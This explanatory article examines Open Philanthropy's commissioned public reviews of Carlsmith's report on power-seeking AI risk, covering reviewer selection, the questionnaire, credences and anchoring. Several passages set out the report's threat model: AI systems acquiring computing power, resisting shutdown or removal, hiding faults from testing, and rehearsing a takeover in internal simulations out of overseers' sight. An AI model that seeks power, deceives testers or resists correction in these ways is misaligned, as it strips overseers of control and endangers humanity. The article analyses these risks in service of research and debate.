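# Commissioned public reviews of AI risk reports as an alternative to journal peer review

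## What did the 2021 report argue, and what is a commissioned public review?

In a commissioned public review, the publisher of a report asks chosen outsiders to assess it and then publishes their assessments. The reviewers have no power to block the report. This is an alternative to journal peer review, in which expert referees advise an editor on whether a paper should appear and in what form. Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) never goes through a journal. Think tanks, charities and AI companies post long reports on their own websites, and readers outside the field have few ways to tell whether anyone competent and independent has looked for flaws in them.

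In 2021, the funder Open Philanthropy tried to arrange such a check. Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst there, had written *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long draft on whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a credence (his subjective probability that it is true), and estimated a probability of about 5% that all six are true. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers for criticism and their own credences, and published most of their responses with Carlsmith's replies.

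### A funder's draft

Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given more than $4 billion with its help, and that it had supported AI safety since 2015. When it published the draft, it was therefore already funding work on the risk that the draft assessed. It had a stake in the answer and also a practical use for it, since a 5% risk and a 0.1% risk might justify rather different budgets.

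Carlsmith (2021) presented *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on 28 April 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned with such risks write. He linked to a public Google document and invited feedback. The draft was part of an Open Philanthropy project called "Worldview Investigations", but Carlsmith stressed that the views were rough, unstable and his own, not the institution's. In the acknowledgements, he thanked 22 people for input on earlier stages, many of them AI safety researchers. He also conceded in the draft that he was worried about the subject and that the people he talked to most about it were heavily selected for being worried too, which is a fair reason to want readers from elsewhere.

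The argument was older than the draft. Carlsmith's contribution was to state it so that people could dispute it one step at a time, and opponents have found that useful too. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of the argument he criticises.

### The systems in question

Carlsmith worries about a kind of AI he calls an APS system (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could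 work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is not an APS system because it lacks strategic awareness. It plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the game. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not be choosing its words to advance any objective. Several simple systems can, however, add up to an APS system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with one program to propose plans, another to predict earnings and a third to judge whether a plan is legal. Together the programs pursue the company's long-term earnings, even though none of them does so alone.

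In Carlsmith's account, an APS system is dangerous if it is PS-misaligned, meaning that problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned in his sense, because the error did not come from its objectives. A system can also be misaligned without seeking power. He describes a program running an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another because its objectives are faulty. People might suffer badly, but the program is not trying to acquire anything, and engineers can step in and correct it. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being removed from the grid.

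Carlsmith's case for expecting the worse behaviour relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Money, computing resources and continued existence help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective would usually have a reason to want them. He points to an experiment at the AI company OpenAI in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. The experimenters rewarded the players only for staying hidden or for finding the others, yet both teams learned to take control of objects in the arena. The hiders locked blocks and ramps in place, and the seekers moved a ramp to get into the hiders' room.

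One objection is that many intelligent humans show little interest in power. Carlsmith answers that most people are unwilling to make the sacrifices that gaining it requires. Few will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. He presents the thesis as an empirical claim that may have exceptions, and says this part of the argument is among the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead. For instance, developers might be able to train systems that never consider power-seeking plans.

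### Six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
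| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
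| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends few pages on Timelines. He relies on other Open Philanthropy investigations, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that estimated a more than 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number. For Incentives, he argues mainly that planning and strategic awareness are useful for the jobs people want done. Developers might also find that the most efficient way to build a useful system produces these properties even if nobody wants them. He puts the probability of this premise at 80%, and not higher, because he has some doubt about his own intuitions, since people have often wrongly claimed that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task.

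Alignment Difficulty is the easiest premise to oversimplify. It compares two engineering problems and concerns only what Carlsmith calls practical alignment. A fully PS-aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation. A practically PS-aligned system need only avoid doing so in the situations it actually meets, so its owners could keep a flawed system safe by limiting its abilities or its surroundings. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very hard. He was much less sure about practical alignment, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many faults before deployment, and partly because a system that successfully hides its faults would need a rather specific set of motives. He therefore gave the premise a probability of 40%, although he thought that competition or misjudgement might lead people to deploy doubtful systems even without any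 deception.

The threshold in High-Impact Failures is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting this step was that he expected warning shots, meaning early, survivable failures that alert people to the danger, and damage on that scale would require the world to have responded badly to them. Disempowerment involves a much bigger jump, from very expensive accidents to the loss of human control everywhere, and he did not think the first had to lead to the second. In the final premise, he followed the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without human extinction. He admitted that he had not thought much about this step. He also allowed that sharing power with AI systems might be right, provided that humans choose it knowingly.

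### From six credences to one number

The multiplication does not require the premises to be independent of one another. It uses the standard rule for a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who doubts that APS systems will exist by 2070 should count that doubt only under Timelines. For Incentives, she has to assume that such systems are feasible, and for Disempowerment, she has to imagine a world in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. This is harder than it sounds, and anyone who doesn't fully imagine it will count the same doubt several times.

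The result is most sensitive to the two credences of 40%. Together they reduce the total by a factor of more than six, compared with a factor of about three for the other four premises combined. Raising Alignment Difficulty to 80% while keeping the other credences the same would bring the total above 10%.

Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact figure. When he replaced his credences with low-end and high-end values, the overall probability ran from about 0.1% to about 40%, a factor of 400. Even his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% with his mood and with whichever considerations were on his mind. (The reviewers' own figures later fell on both sides of his 5%, and by May 2022 he had himself moved above 10%.)

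He also knew that critics of this method allege a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many steps, underestimates the probability of each, and so gets too low a product. As a partial check, he restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he chose both sets of numbers and, as he acknowledged, had tried to make them consistent. He noted too that a catastrophe of this kind could occur even if one of the premises were false, so he regarded 5% as a lower bound and would have added perhaps a percentage point or two.

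### Two kinds of review

In journal peer review, an author submits a manuscript and an editor decides whether to send it to experts in the field, often two or three. These referees are usually anonymous to the author and sometimes do not know who the author is. They report on errors, gaps and originality, and recommend that the editor accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. The editor makes the decision, and several rounds may follow. Most journals then publish the final paper without the referees' reports, so readers know that it passed but not what doubts the referees had or how serious those doubts were.

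In a commissioned public review, the publisher of a report picks the reviewers, asks them for written assessments, and publishes the results. There is no decision to accept or reject the report. Carlsmith's draft had been online since April when the reviews appeared in December, so a harsh review could hurt its reputation but couldn't block its publication. Most of the reviewers signed their reviews. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, is typical. Soares published it with permission and light editing, and Carlsmith's replies appear beside the points they address. Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but argued that its 5% risk estimate was much too low. A journal referee would have made that argument to an editor in private, whereas here any reader can follow the dispute and judge it.

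Commissioning reviews also differs from opening a comment thread, which Carlsmith had done too. Two days after the announcement, Rob Bensinger objected in the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that putting the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen, which he thought was a lot of confidence. Carlsmith replied at length. The exchange is a good one, but commenters select themselves and respond to whatever catches their attention. A publisher that commissions reviews can find people who would never have joined the thread and ask them all the same questions. But it can also choose reviewers who suit it. A journal reduces that danger by leaving the choice to an editor with no stake in the paper.

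No journal was an obvious fit for Carlsmith's report. The table of contents of the draft he put online (Carlsmith 2021) lists sections up to page 69, far beyond the length of an ordinary article. The draft also covers an awkward mix of subjects: forecasts of computing, the training of neural networks, commercial incentives, international coordination, and the moral question of what would count as a catastrophe. A philosophy editor could have found referees for the definitions and the last premise, but probably not for the timelines. A machine learning conference would normally expect experiments or theorems, and the draft has neither. Its headline result is Carlsmith's own credence, which a referee can dispute but has no standard way to verify. He later cut the text to less than half its length, as he explained in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, and an academic press published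 a version in 2025 as a chapter of the peer-reviewed volume *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

### Chronology

- **April 2021:** Carlsmith releases the draft and invites comments.
- **Summer 2021:** Outside reviewers write their assessments.
- **16 December 2021:** Carlsmith publishes the first set of reviews, with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).
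- **June 2022:** He posts the report on the preprint server arXiv as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with a note on his higher estimate.
- **October 2022:** He adds a review by Eli Lifland.
- **July 2023:** He adds a review by Ben Levinstein, which brings the public reviews to twelve.
- **October 2023:** He adds reviews and forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people selected for a strong record in forecasting contests. The forecasting company Good Judgment had gathered them with Open Philanthropy's money.

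## Who reviewed the report, and how were they chosen?

Open Philanthropy received at least thirteen individual reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and twelve are public. A thirteenth came from an academic economist working on AI who, Carlsmith reports, declined to make it public in this format. That is a pity, because the Incentives premise is largely a question about economics. Ten of the twelve public reviewers signed their names, but Carlsmith lists them by name only, so readers new to the field have to look them up. The two anonymous reviewers are identified only by occupation.

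The table lists each reviewer's post at about the time of the review. Aschenbrenner and Nanda had recently left university and had no long-term post, so their entries are less precise.

| Reviewer | Post at the time | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Recent graduate of Columbia University | Economics |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | AI governance |
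| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, Center on Long-Term Risk | AI forecasting |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Theory of belief and decision |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster with the group Samotsvety | Forecasting |
| Neel Nanda | Recent Cambridge graduate entering AI safety research | Mathematics, AI safety |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI alignment |
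| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Ethics and decision theory |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Ethics and rationality |
| David Wallace | Philosopher, University of Pittsburgh | Philosophy of physics |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | Software |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | Computer science |

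Several of these reviewers are better known now than they were then. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, later worked together at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate" and said he was no expert on when APS systems might arrive.

### Routes onto the list

A commenter on the post that collected the reviews called the group of reviewers somewhat surprising, particularly for its lack of mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that Open Philanthropy had approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report, in either direction, and it wanted to understand the best objections. It approached a few others to learn how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. A few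 came after it told the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre for philosophers and economists, that it was open to reviews from people there. The rest came by "other miscellaneous routes".

Carlsmith did not say how each reviewer was chosen. Some cases are easy to guess. Tarsney and Thorstad worked at GPI, Soares was a well-known pessimist, and Aschenbrenner fits the description of a thoughtful person from another field. Garfinkel is harder to place because he had published doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk but also knew Carlsmith and had seen the draft develop. Carlsmith's use of "we" suggests that he helped choose the reviewers.

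The last two reviews came later, and little is recorded about how they came about. Lifland posted his on 30 September 2022. He had already been in touch with Carlsmith, whose replies he included and whom he thanked for discussing one of the points. Levinstein's review was added to the list with no explanation beyond the date. Carlsmith writes that Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, but he is introducing the whole collection and does not say who first approached whom in these two cases.

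Lifland and Levinstein could also read ten finished reviews before writing their own. Lifland used them, since one of his main complaints extends an argument he credits to Soares. Doing so may well have improved his review. But if his credences are closer to Soares's than to Carlsmith's, that agreement is weaker evidence than if he and Soares had reached similar figures independently.

### What hand-picked critics can establish

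Choosing reviewers because they disagree is a good way to find objections. Someone who has thought for years that the danger is much greater than 5%, or much smaller, will usually know which step to attack and will have heard the standard replies. Soares and Aschenbrenner disagreed with the report in opposite directions, but both focused on how well people would respond once dangerous systems were in use. Soares expected an incompetent response, while Aschenbrenner expected competition between powerful actors, along with other AI systems, to keep a rogue system in check. Such objections are useful to an author even if hardly anyone else holds them, because they can be assessed on their merits.

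The same method cannot show what experts believe on average, because Open Philanthropy more or less decided how many optimists and pessimists to invite. Asking three more of Soares's colleagues would probably have raised the average probability, and asking three additional sceptical philosophers would have lowered it, without anyone learning anything new about AI. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't help much, since the median also depends on who was invited.

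Estimating average expert opinion requires researchers to define a population of experts, sample it, and account for people who don't reply. Thorstad notes that many AI researchers expressed sympathy for claims of existential risk in surveys of this general kind by Katja Grace and colleagues, from 2016 and 2022. But respondents can fill in a survey quickly without having studied any particular argument, whereas Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers to read a very long one and say where it failed.

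Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers for their general reaction, and they might have served as a small, informal sample of thoughtful outsiders. But nobody has published which reviewers these were, so readers can't distinguish them from the people chosen for their known views. A short note beside each name saying why that person was chosen would have solved this.

### The missing machine-learning researchers

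Carlsmith replied to the commenter that he would be interested in more reviews from mainstream machine-learning researchers, but that understanding their reaction "wasn't our priority here". This seems reasonable for about half of the report, because Incentives, Disempowerment and Catastrophe depend heavily on economics, politics and ethics, where people who train neural networks have no special authority.

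This answer is weaker for Alignment Difficulty, because whether training tends to produce power-seeking systems is partly a technical question, and few of the reviewers had much experience of training large systems. The anonymous engineer worked on an AI research team, though not necessarily as a researcher. The anonymous academic could have specialised in almost any part of computer science. Nanda was at the start of his career, and Soares's institute was best known for mathematical theory. The AI safety researchers who had commented on earlier drafts did so privately.

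In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel doubted that a feedforward network could plan after training. Information passes through such a network's fixed series of layers only once. A chess player can try out moves in her head until she finds a better one, but this kind of network has no obvious way to use extra thinking time. Carlsmith replied that it could in principle simulate the results of several actions during its single pass and choose between them. The disagreement was relevant because the definition of an APS system includes planning.

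The two men continued their exchange in the comments under the collected reviews, where Garfinkel allowed that a feedforward network might plan in a loose sense, but only if it had a huge number of layers. Another commenter then cited experiments by a researcher named Jones on how far extra capacity in a game-playing network can replace the search through possible moves that such programs normally do during play. The commenter thought the extra capacity required was fairly modest.

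That finding doesn't settle the argument, since a network might play equally well without doing anything we would call planning. Still, Garfinkel and Carlsmith, neither of them a machine-learning researcher, had been debating the question from first principles when relevant measurements existed. A specialist reviewer might have mentioned those measurements at the start.

### Were the reviewers experts?

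Thorstad made a broader complaint in June 2023 while arguing for journal peer review. He wrote that commenters on online forums have rarely spent years studying the topic, and typically lack a terminal degree in the field and a record of similar publications. He thought the reviewers that leading foundations select often share many of these shortcomings, though to a lesser extent.

The complaint fits some of Carlsmith's reviewers much better than others. Five of the twelve were academics. Levinstein, Tarsney, Wallace and Thorstad himself were philosophers with doctorates and papers in scholarly journals, and the anonymous computer scientist also worked in a university. However, a philosopher can be well qualified to examine the structure of an argument without knowing much about its subject. Wallace, for example, made his name with work on quantum mechanics. He was well qualified to test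 Carlsmith's reasoning, but his forecast of when APS systems will arrive doesn't deserve extra weight because he is a professor.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a different qualification, which Thorstad's test would miss. They had experience making numerical forecasts, and Lifland's group, Samotsvety, had a strong record in forecasting contests. This is relevant to a report whose main result is a probability, but it is limited evidence. Contest questions usually resolve within months or a few years, and skill at those may not extend to forecasts about 2070.

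In 2021, few people had a long record of work on whether AI might take power from humanity, and many of those who did had entered the field because they thought it might. A panel made up only of these specialists would have met Thorstad's criteria better but might well have been less independent. His complaint seems to me strongest on machine learning, where there were many qualified people and Open Philanthropy mostly didn't use them.

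### Ties to the author and the funder

Garfinkel is the clearest case of a reviewer who was close to the work. He wrote that he had already met many of the report's points in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith, and that he would otherwise surely have changed his mind on more of them while reading. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel for feedback on the earlier draft and called his work on AI risk arguments an important inspiration. A journal editor might have ruled him out as a referee for those reasons. He still disagreed with Carlsmith, and his credences implied an overall probability of 0.4%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's.

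Most of the institutional ties were to Oxford. Carlsmith took his doctorate in philosophy there, and his CV lists a doctoral scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Garfinkel worked. Tarsney and Thorstad were at GPI, also at Oxford. Even Wallace, who seems one of the more distant reviewers, had spent much of his career at Oxford before moving to the United States. Thorstad later co-edited the volume with Carlsmith's chapter. That can't have affected his review, but it suggests how small this community is.

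Open Philanthropy, which published the report, had also made large grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and GPI, where at least four of the reviewers (Soares, Garfinkel, Tarsney and Thorstad) worked. Thorstad has argued that reviewers in this position have a reason to soften their criticism and add praise if they want to stay on good terms with a foundation. The reviews contain plenty of praise. Aschenbrenner called the report "extremely useful and enlightening", and Garfinkel was extremely impressed by its depth and even-handedness. But Aschenbrenner, too, put the overall probability at only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, so any softening does not seem to have affected the reviewers' estimates.

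Shared assumptions are probably a bigger concern than flattery. People who move in the same circles and read the same authors can disagree sharply about a probability while overlooking the same flaw in the question's framing, so a wide spread of answers doesn't protect against that. Reviewers with no connection to Open Philanthropy or Oxford would have offered some protection, but few on the list clearly fit that description.

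### Payment

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published what it paid any of the twelve reviewers, or confirmed that it paid them all. The only public figure is for the separate panel of 21 superforecasters, for which Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. That is $11,000 per forecaster, but it is a poor guide to anyone's fee, because Good Judgment had its own costs and the contract covered not only Carlsmith's report but also forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and whether it will cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy notes on the same page that it does not usually publish details of contractor agreements, so the lack of information about the reviewers' pay does not suggest that they were unpaid.

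The best hint that the reviewers were paid is in Thorstad's 2023 criticism. He wrote that foundations had commissioned reviews and "generously paid" for them, and he named Open Philanthropy as one that commissions reviews. He had been one of its reviewers, so he was in a position to know. But he gave no amount and was describing a general practice, so his remark does not establish who was paid for reviewing this report, or how much.

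A fee should not count against a review, since reading a report of this length and answering a long questionnaire takes days, and few busy academics would do it as a favour. Readers should still know about payment when the payer also funds work on the risk under review. In a later comment, Thorstad recalled that not all of the academic reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned for its better-known reports were enthusiastic. In his own review, he put the overall probability at 0.00002%, or one in five million, so if Open Philanthropy paid him, the payment did not make him agree with the report.

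## What were the reviewers asked, and how were their answers published?

Most of the reviewers filled in the same form, whose twenty questions follow the order of Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy told them to read the report first and said short answers were fine. They were to email the finished form to a member of its staff, who would by default pass it to Carlsmith so he could improve the next version. Reviewers could send private comments to the staff member in a separate email. They could also write comments in their own copy of the draft, and email or call Carlsmith while they were reading.

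That last offer is unusual, because a journal referee normally has no contact with the author and has to guess what an unclear passage means. A call could clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, but it would also let the author argue his case before the reviewer had settled on any numbers.

| Part of the form | Comments requested | Probability requested |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Does the project make sense? What is the key argument? Is the report clear, reasonable and convincing? | None |
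| Timelines | Any objections to the definition of an APS system? | Timelines |
| Incentives | Are the reasons persuasive? | Incentives |
| Alignment | Is the discussion persuasive? | None |
| Deployment | Is the discussion persuasive? | Alignment Difficulty |
| Correction | Is the discussion persuasive? | High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment |
| Catastrophe | Any comments? | Catastrophe |
| Overall probabilities | Do any of Carlsmith's numbers seem unreasonable? Any final comments? | All six premises together |
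| Permissions | May Open Philanthropy publish the answers? May it add the reviewer's name? | None |

Each part opens with a short summary of what Carlsmith had argued, and footnotes repeat some of his definitions. One footnote explains "incentives" by saying that if people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Under this definition, a reviewer could accept the Incentives premise while thinking that nobody would want strategic awareness for its own sake.

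Asking reviewers to summarise the argument tested whether they had understood it. Garfinkel restated it in eight steps, with the main justification for each. Carlsmith replied that this was basically what he had meant, except that Garfinkel's picture of planning was more specific than his own. This difference turned out to matter a good deal. Aschenbrenner wrote only that the argument was clear and generally well laid out, so Carlsmith could not tell how Aschenbrenner had understood it.

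### Betting on a ten-sided die

Open Philanthropy knew it was asking for precise answers to imprecise questions. It explained that it wanted only a loose sense of each reviewer's view, and that it found even rough probabilities more useful than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk".

In a footnote, it offered one way to define such a probability. Suppose you can choose between two lotteries. The first pays $10,000 if Kanye West is the next president, and the second pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a 1. If you prefer the second, you think West has less than a 10% chance. You can find your credence by changing the odds on the die until you no longer care which lottery you get. The prize is the same in both lotteries, so it doesn't matter how much you value money.

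Most of the premises on the form need a more complicated bet than this. Five of the six assume that the earlier ones are true, so a lottery on Disempowerment would have to be void unless the first four premises had come true. The footnote doesn't mention this, although reviewers new to such exercises are most likely to get this part wrong.

The definition also has a problem when the bet is on the end of human power. Someone who expects to have no use for $10,000 after a catastrophe should choose the die even if she thinks the catastrophe is more likely, so the definition, taken literally, would push her stated credence too low. Probably no reviewer took it that literally, and the footnote points to a longer discussion of the complications.

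### The published documents

In the last two questions, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for permission to publish their answers and, separately, their names. It said it preferred names, because they give readers more context, but that anonymity was fine. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner agreed to both. Asking separately let the two anonymous reviewers contribute, though readers can't check their backgrounds. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of being named made anyone less candid.

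Aschenbrenner dated his form 10 August 2021, and Carlsmith put the collection of reviews online about four months later. He published each form as a separate document and inserted his replies, in blue, directly after the passages they answer. The first page of the online copy of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* now links to the reviews.

The documents were published with little editing. Garfinkel contrasts behaviour "produced by planning processes" with behaviour "produced through planning processes", and Carlsmith asks whether the sentence is missing a "not". Garfinkel probably meant to write "learning" in one place, but nobody corrected it. Carlsmith usually marks his replies with his initials, but a few in Aschenbrenner's form lack them, so in a plain-text copy they can look like Aschenbrenner's own words.

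In both of these forms, the exchange stops after Carlsmith's reply, so he has the last word on every point he chose to answer. On whether people could stop a misaligned system, his replies to Aschenbrenner are longer than the objections. Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, often has a third turn, because Rob Bensinger added summaries of Soares's answers to Carlsmith's replies. For instance, Carlsmith asked how much Soares's numbers would change if human-level AI arrived only after 2070. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares would then give humanity much better odds, which was not clear from the original review.

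Carlsmith also published a spreadsheet with one row for each reviewer. Each row summarizes the reviewer's main objections in a few sentences and links to the full review. There is a column for each premise and one for the overall probability, and the last row has Carlsmith's own numbers for comparison.

The columns are useful because reviewers can reach similar totals for different reasons. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner ended up at 0.4% and 0.5%, and both thought APS systems less likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did. But Garfinkel's largest disagreement was over Alignment Difficulty, to which he gave 15%, while Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and disagreed about what would happen afterwards. If Open Philanthropy had published only a verdict from each reviewer, the two would have seemed to agree. Good evidence that developers cannot train power-seeking out of their systems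 should raise Garfinkel's estimate a lot and Aschenbrenner's somewhat less.

### What counts as planning?

The difference Carlsmith had noticed in Garfinkel's summary came up again under Timelines, where reviewers could object to the definition of an APS system. Garfinkel agreed that planning was important but wanted to know exactly why, and what a system's planning implies about the danger.

In Garfinkel's account, every AI system has a policy, a rule that links what it observes to what it does. It can improve the policy by trying things in the real world or in a simulation. Garfinkel called the second process "planning" when the simulation is somehow inside the system. AlphaGo plans, because it works through possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. Dactyl, a robot hand, practised on a Rubik's cube in a simulator, but he called this learning rather than planning because the simulator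 seemed external to the robot.

On this view, planning is dangerous largely because it can hide what a system is working out. Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, by trying, failing and adjusting. Somebody would notice his early attempts and stop him. A system that made its early attempts inside a simulation nobody could interpret might not reveal anything until it was competent.

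Carlsmith replied that they were using different concepts. He cared whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions, even if this doesn't change its policy. Such a system can notice that more power would help it and act accordingly, however it learned to plan. It might learn to plan entirely from real-world experience and then plan a takeover unlike anything its trainers had rewarded.

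The disagreement carried over to Incentives. Garfinkel denied that planners are inherently more useful, arguing that a version of AlphaGo that didn't search through future moves could become equally good with enough experience. He thought people would build planners mainly because they need far less experience to reach a given standard. Carlsmith gave the example of arriving on a new planet and having to build a working car, by a deadline, from whatever strange materials were there. He found it hard to see how anything could do this without predicting the results of its actions. The spreadsheet shows that both men gave Incentives 80%, although they understood the premise differently.

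After publication, Garfinkel commented under the reviews that he and Carlsmith still hadn't understood each other. Carlsmith then distinguished "Joe-planning" from "Ben-planning" and proposed a test in which a system runs simulations to answer a problem and then gets the same problem again. If the first round of simulations can help it do better the second time, it is capable of Ben-planning. Joe-planning requires only that the simulations help determine the answer. Carlsmith granted that Ben-planning brings extra dangers, because the system can change its own behaviour without new data. But he thought the argument that capable systems would seek power needed only Joe-planning.

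This was progress, although the test probably doesn't capture what Garfinkel meant. His standard example of a planner was AlphaGo with its search. If that program gets the same position twice, with the first search cleared in between, it will search again from the beginning and do no better. Garfinkel's own test was whether a system makes better decisions when it has more time to think, which Carlsmith treated as a largely separate issue.

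Soares understood agentic planning in a third way, as a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. He would apply the term to any AI that could design a machine to do a specific job in the real world. Thorstad also asked for the term to be clarified. When several careful readers have trouble with the same definition, the definition is probably at fault. Readers can see this problem in the published forms, but a table of probabilities would not have revealed it.

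### Answers that don't fit their columns

The spreadsheet makes the answers look more comparable than they are. The clearest example is the anonymous computer scientist, whose credence for Catastrophe is listed as far below 0.1%. Taken as an answer to the question on the form, this means that if AI systems permanently took power from practically all of humanity, it would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. A few people might believe that, but it seems likelier that the reviewer forgot to assume the five earlier premises and estimated how probable such a catastrophe is overall. A note in the spreadsheet mentions a possible misinterpretation. According to another note, the same reviewer's answer on Timelines could be either "more than 99%" or "more than 0.99%", a difference of a factor of 100. Asking the reviewer might have settled both points, but the notes remain in the spreadsheet.

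Garfinkel understood the questions but found it hard to answer High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, because he did not know what sort of trillion-dollar damage to imagine. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic, the collapse of a very valuable company or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would suggest a much more frightening kind of misalignment than others. He would have preferred to skip the first question and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith accepted that there was some ambiguity and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a successful economy of their own. The form added to the difficulty by giving the two premises a single comment question, so reviewers had no obvious place to explain each number.

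Aschenbrenner answered a narrower question than the one on the form. He gave 20% under Disempowerment, but explained that he was mostly counting catastrophic cases. He left out most of the milder cases, in which AI systems with slightly wrong goals end up in charge and people don't much mind. His figure still appears in the same column as everyone else's.

Soares worked from the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix instead of using the form. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He also replaced APS systems with his own idea of an AI system worth worrying about, and said he would rather do that than contort his thinking to fit Carlsmith's. His review is one of the most informative because it shows how someone with a very different picture of the problem would set it up, but it can't be compared with the others premise by premise.

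The overall column has a similar weakness, because Open Philanthropy asked for the reviewer's "own rough overall probability" without saying whether to multiply the earlier answers or make a fresh judgement. Garfinkel multiplied and got 0.4%. He later wrote that this surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% because he thought the multiplication misleading. The column heading warns that the figures are not necessarily products, but it would have been better to ask every reviewer for both numbers. A similar survey of superforecasters in 2023 included an extra question about the difference.

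### Seeing the author's numbers first

Reviewers had read Carlsmith's credences before they gave their own, so their answers may have been affected by anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel was irrelevant to the question, but Carlsmith's numbers came with a long argument by someone the reviewers had reason to respect. Some movement towards his numbers would therefore be rational, and it is hard to distinguish from anchoring.

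The form does not list Carlsmith's credences until the reviewer has given all six of her own. This did little to prevent anchoring, since reviewers had been told to read the report first. On the form he returned to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" for Alignment Difficulty and accepted the 65% for High-Impact Failures in almost the same words. For Incentives, he noted that Carlsmith's 80% seemed right. He wrote that the report's 65% for Timelines seemed too high, and for Disempowerment and Catastrophe he put a question mark after each of his own figures, with Carlsmith's beside it. He was in effect editing Carlsmith's estimates, and he kept three of the six unchanged. One reader who tried the exercise in the comments admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report".

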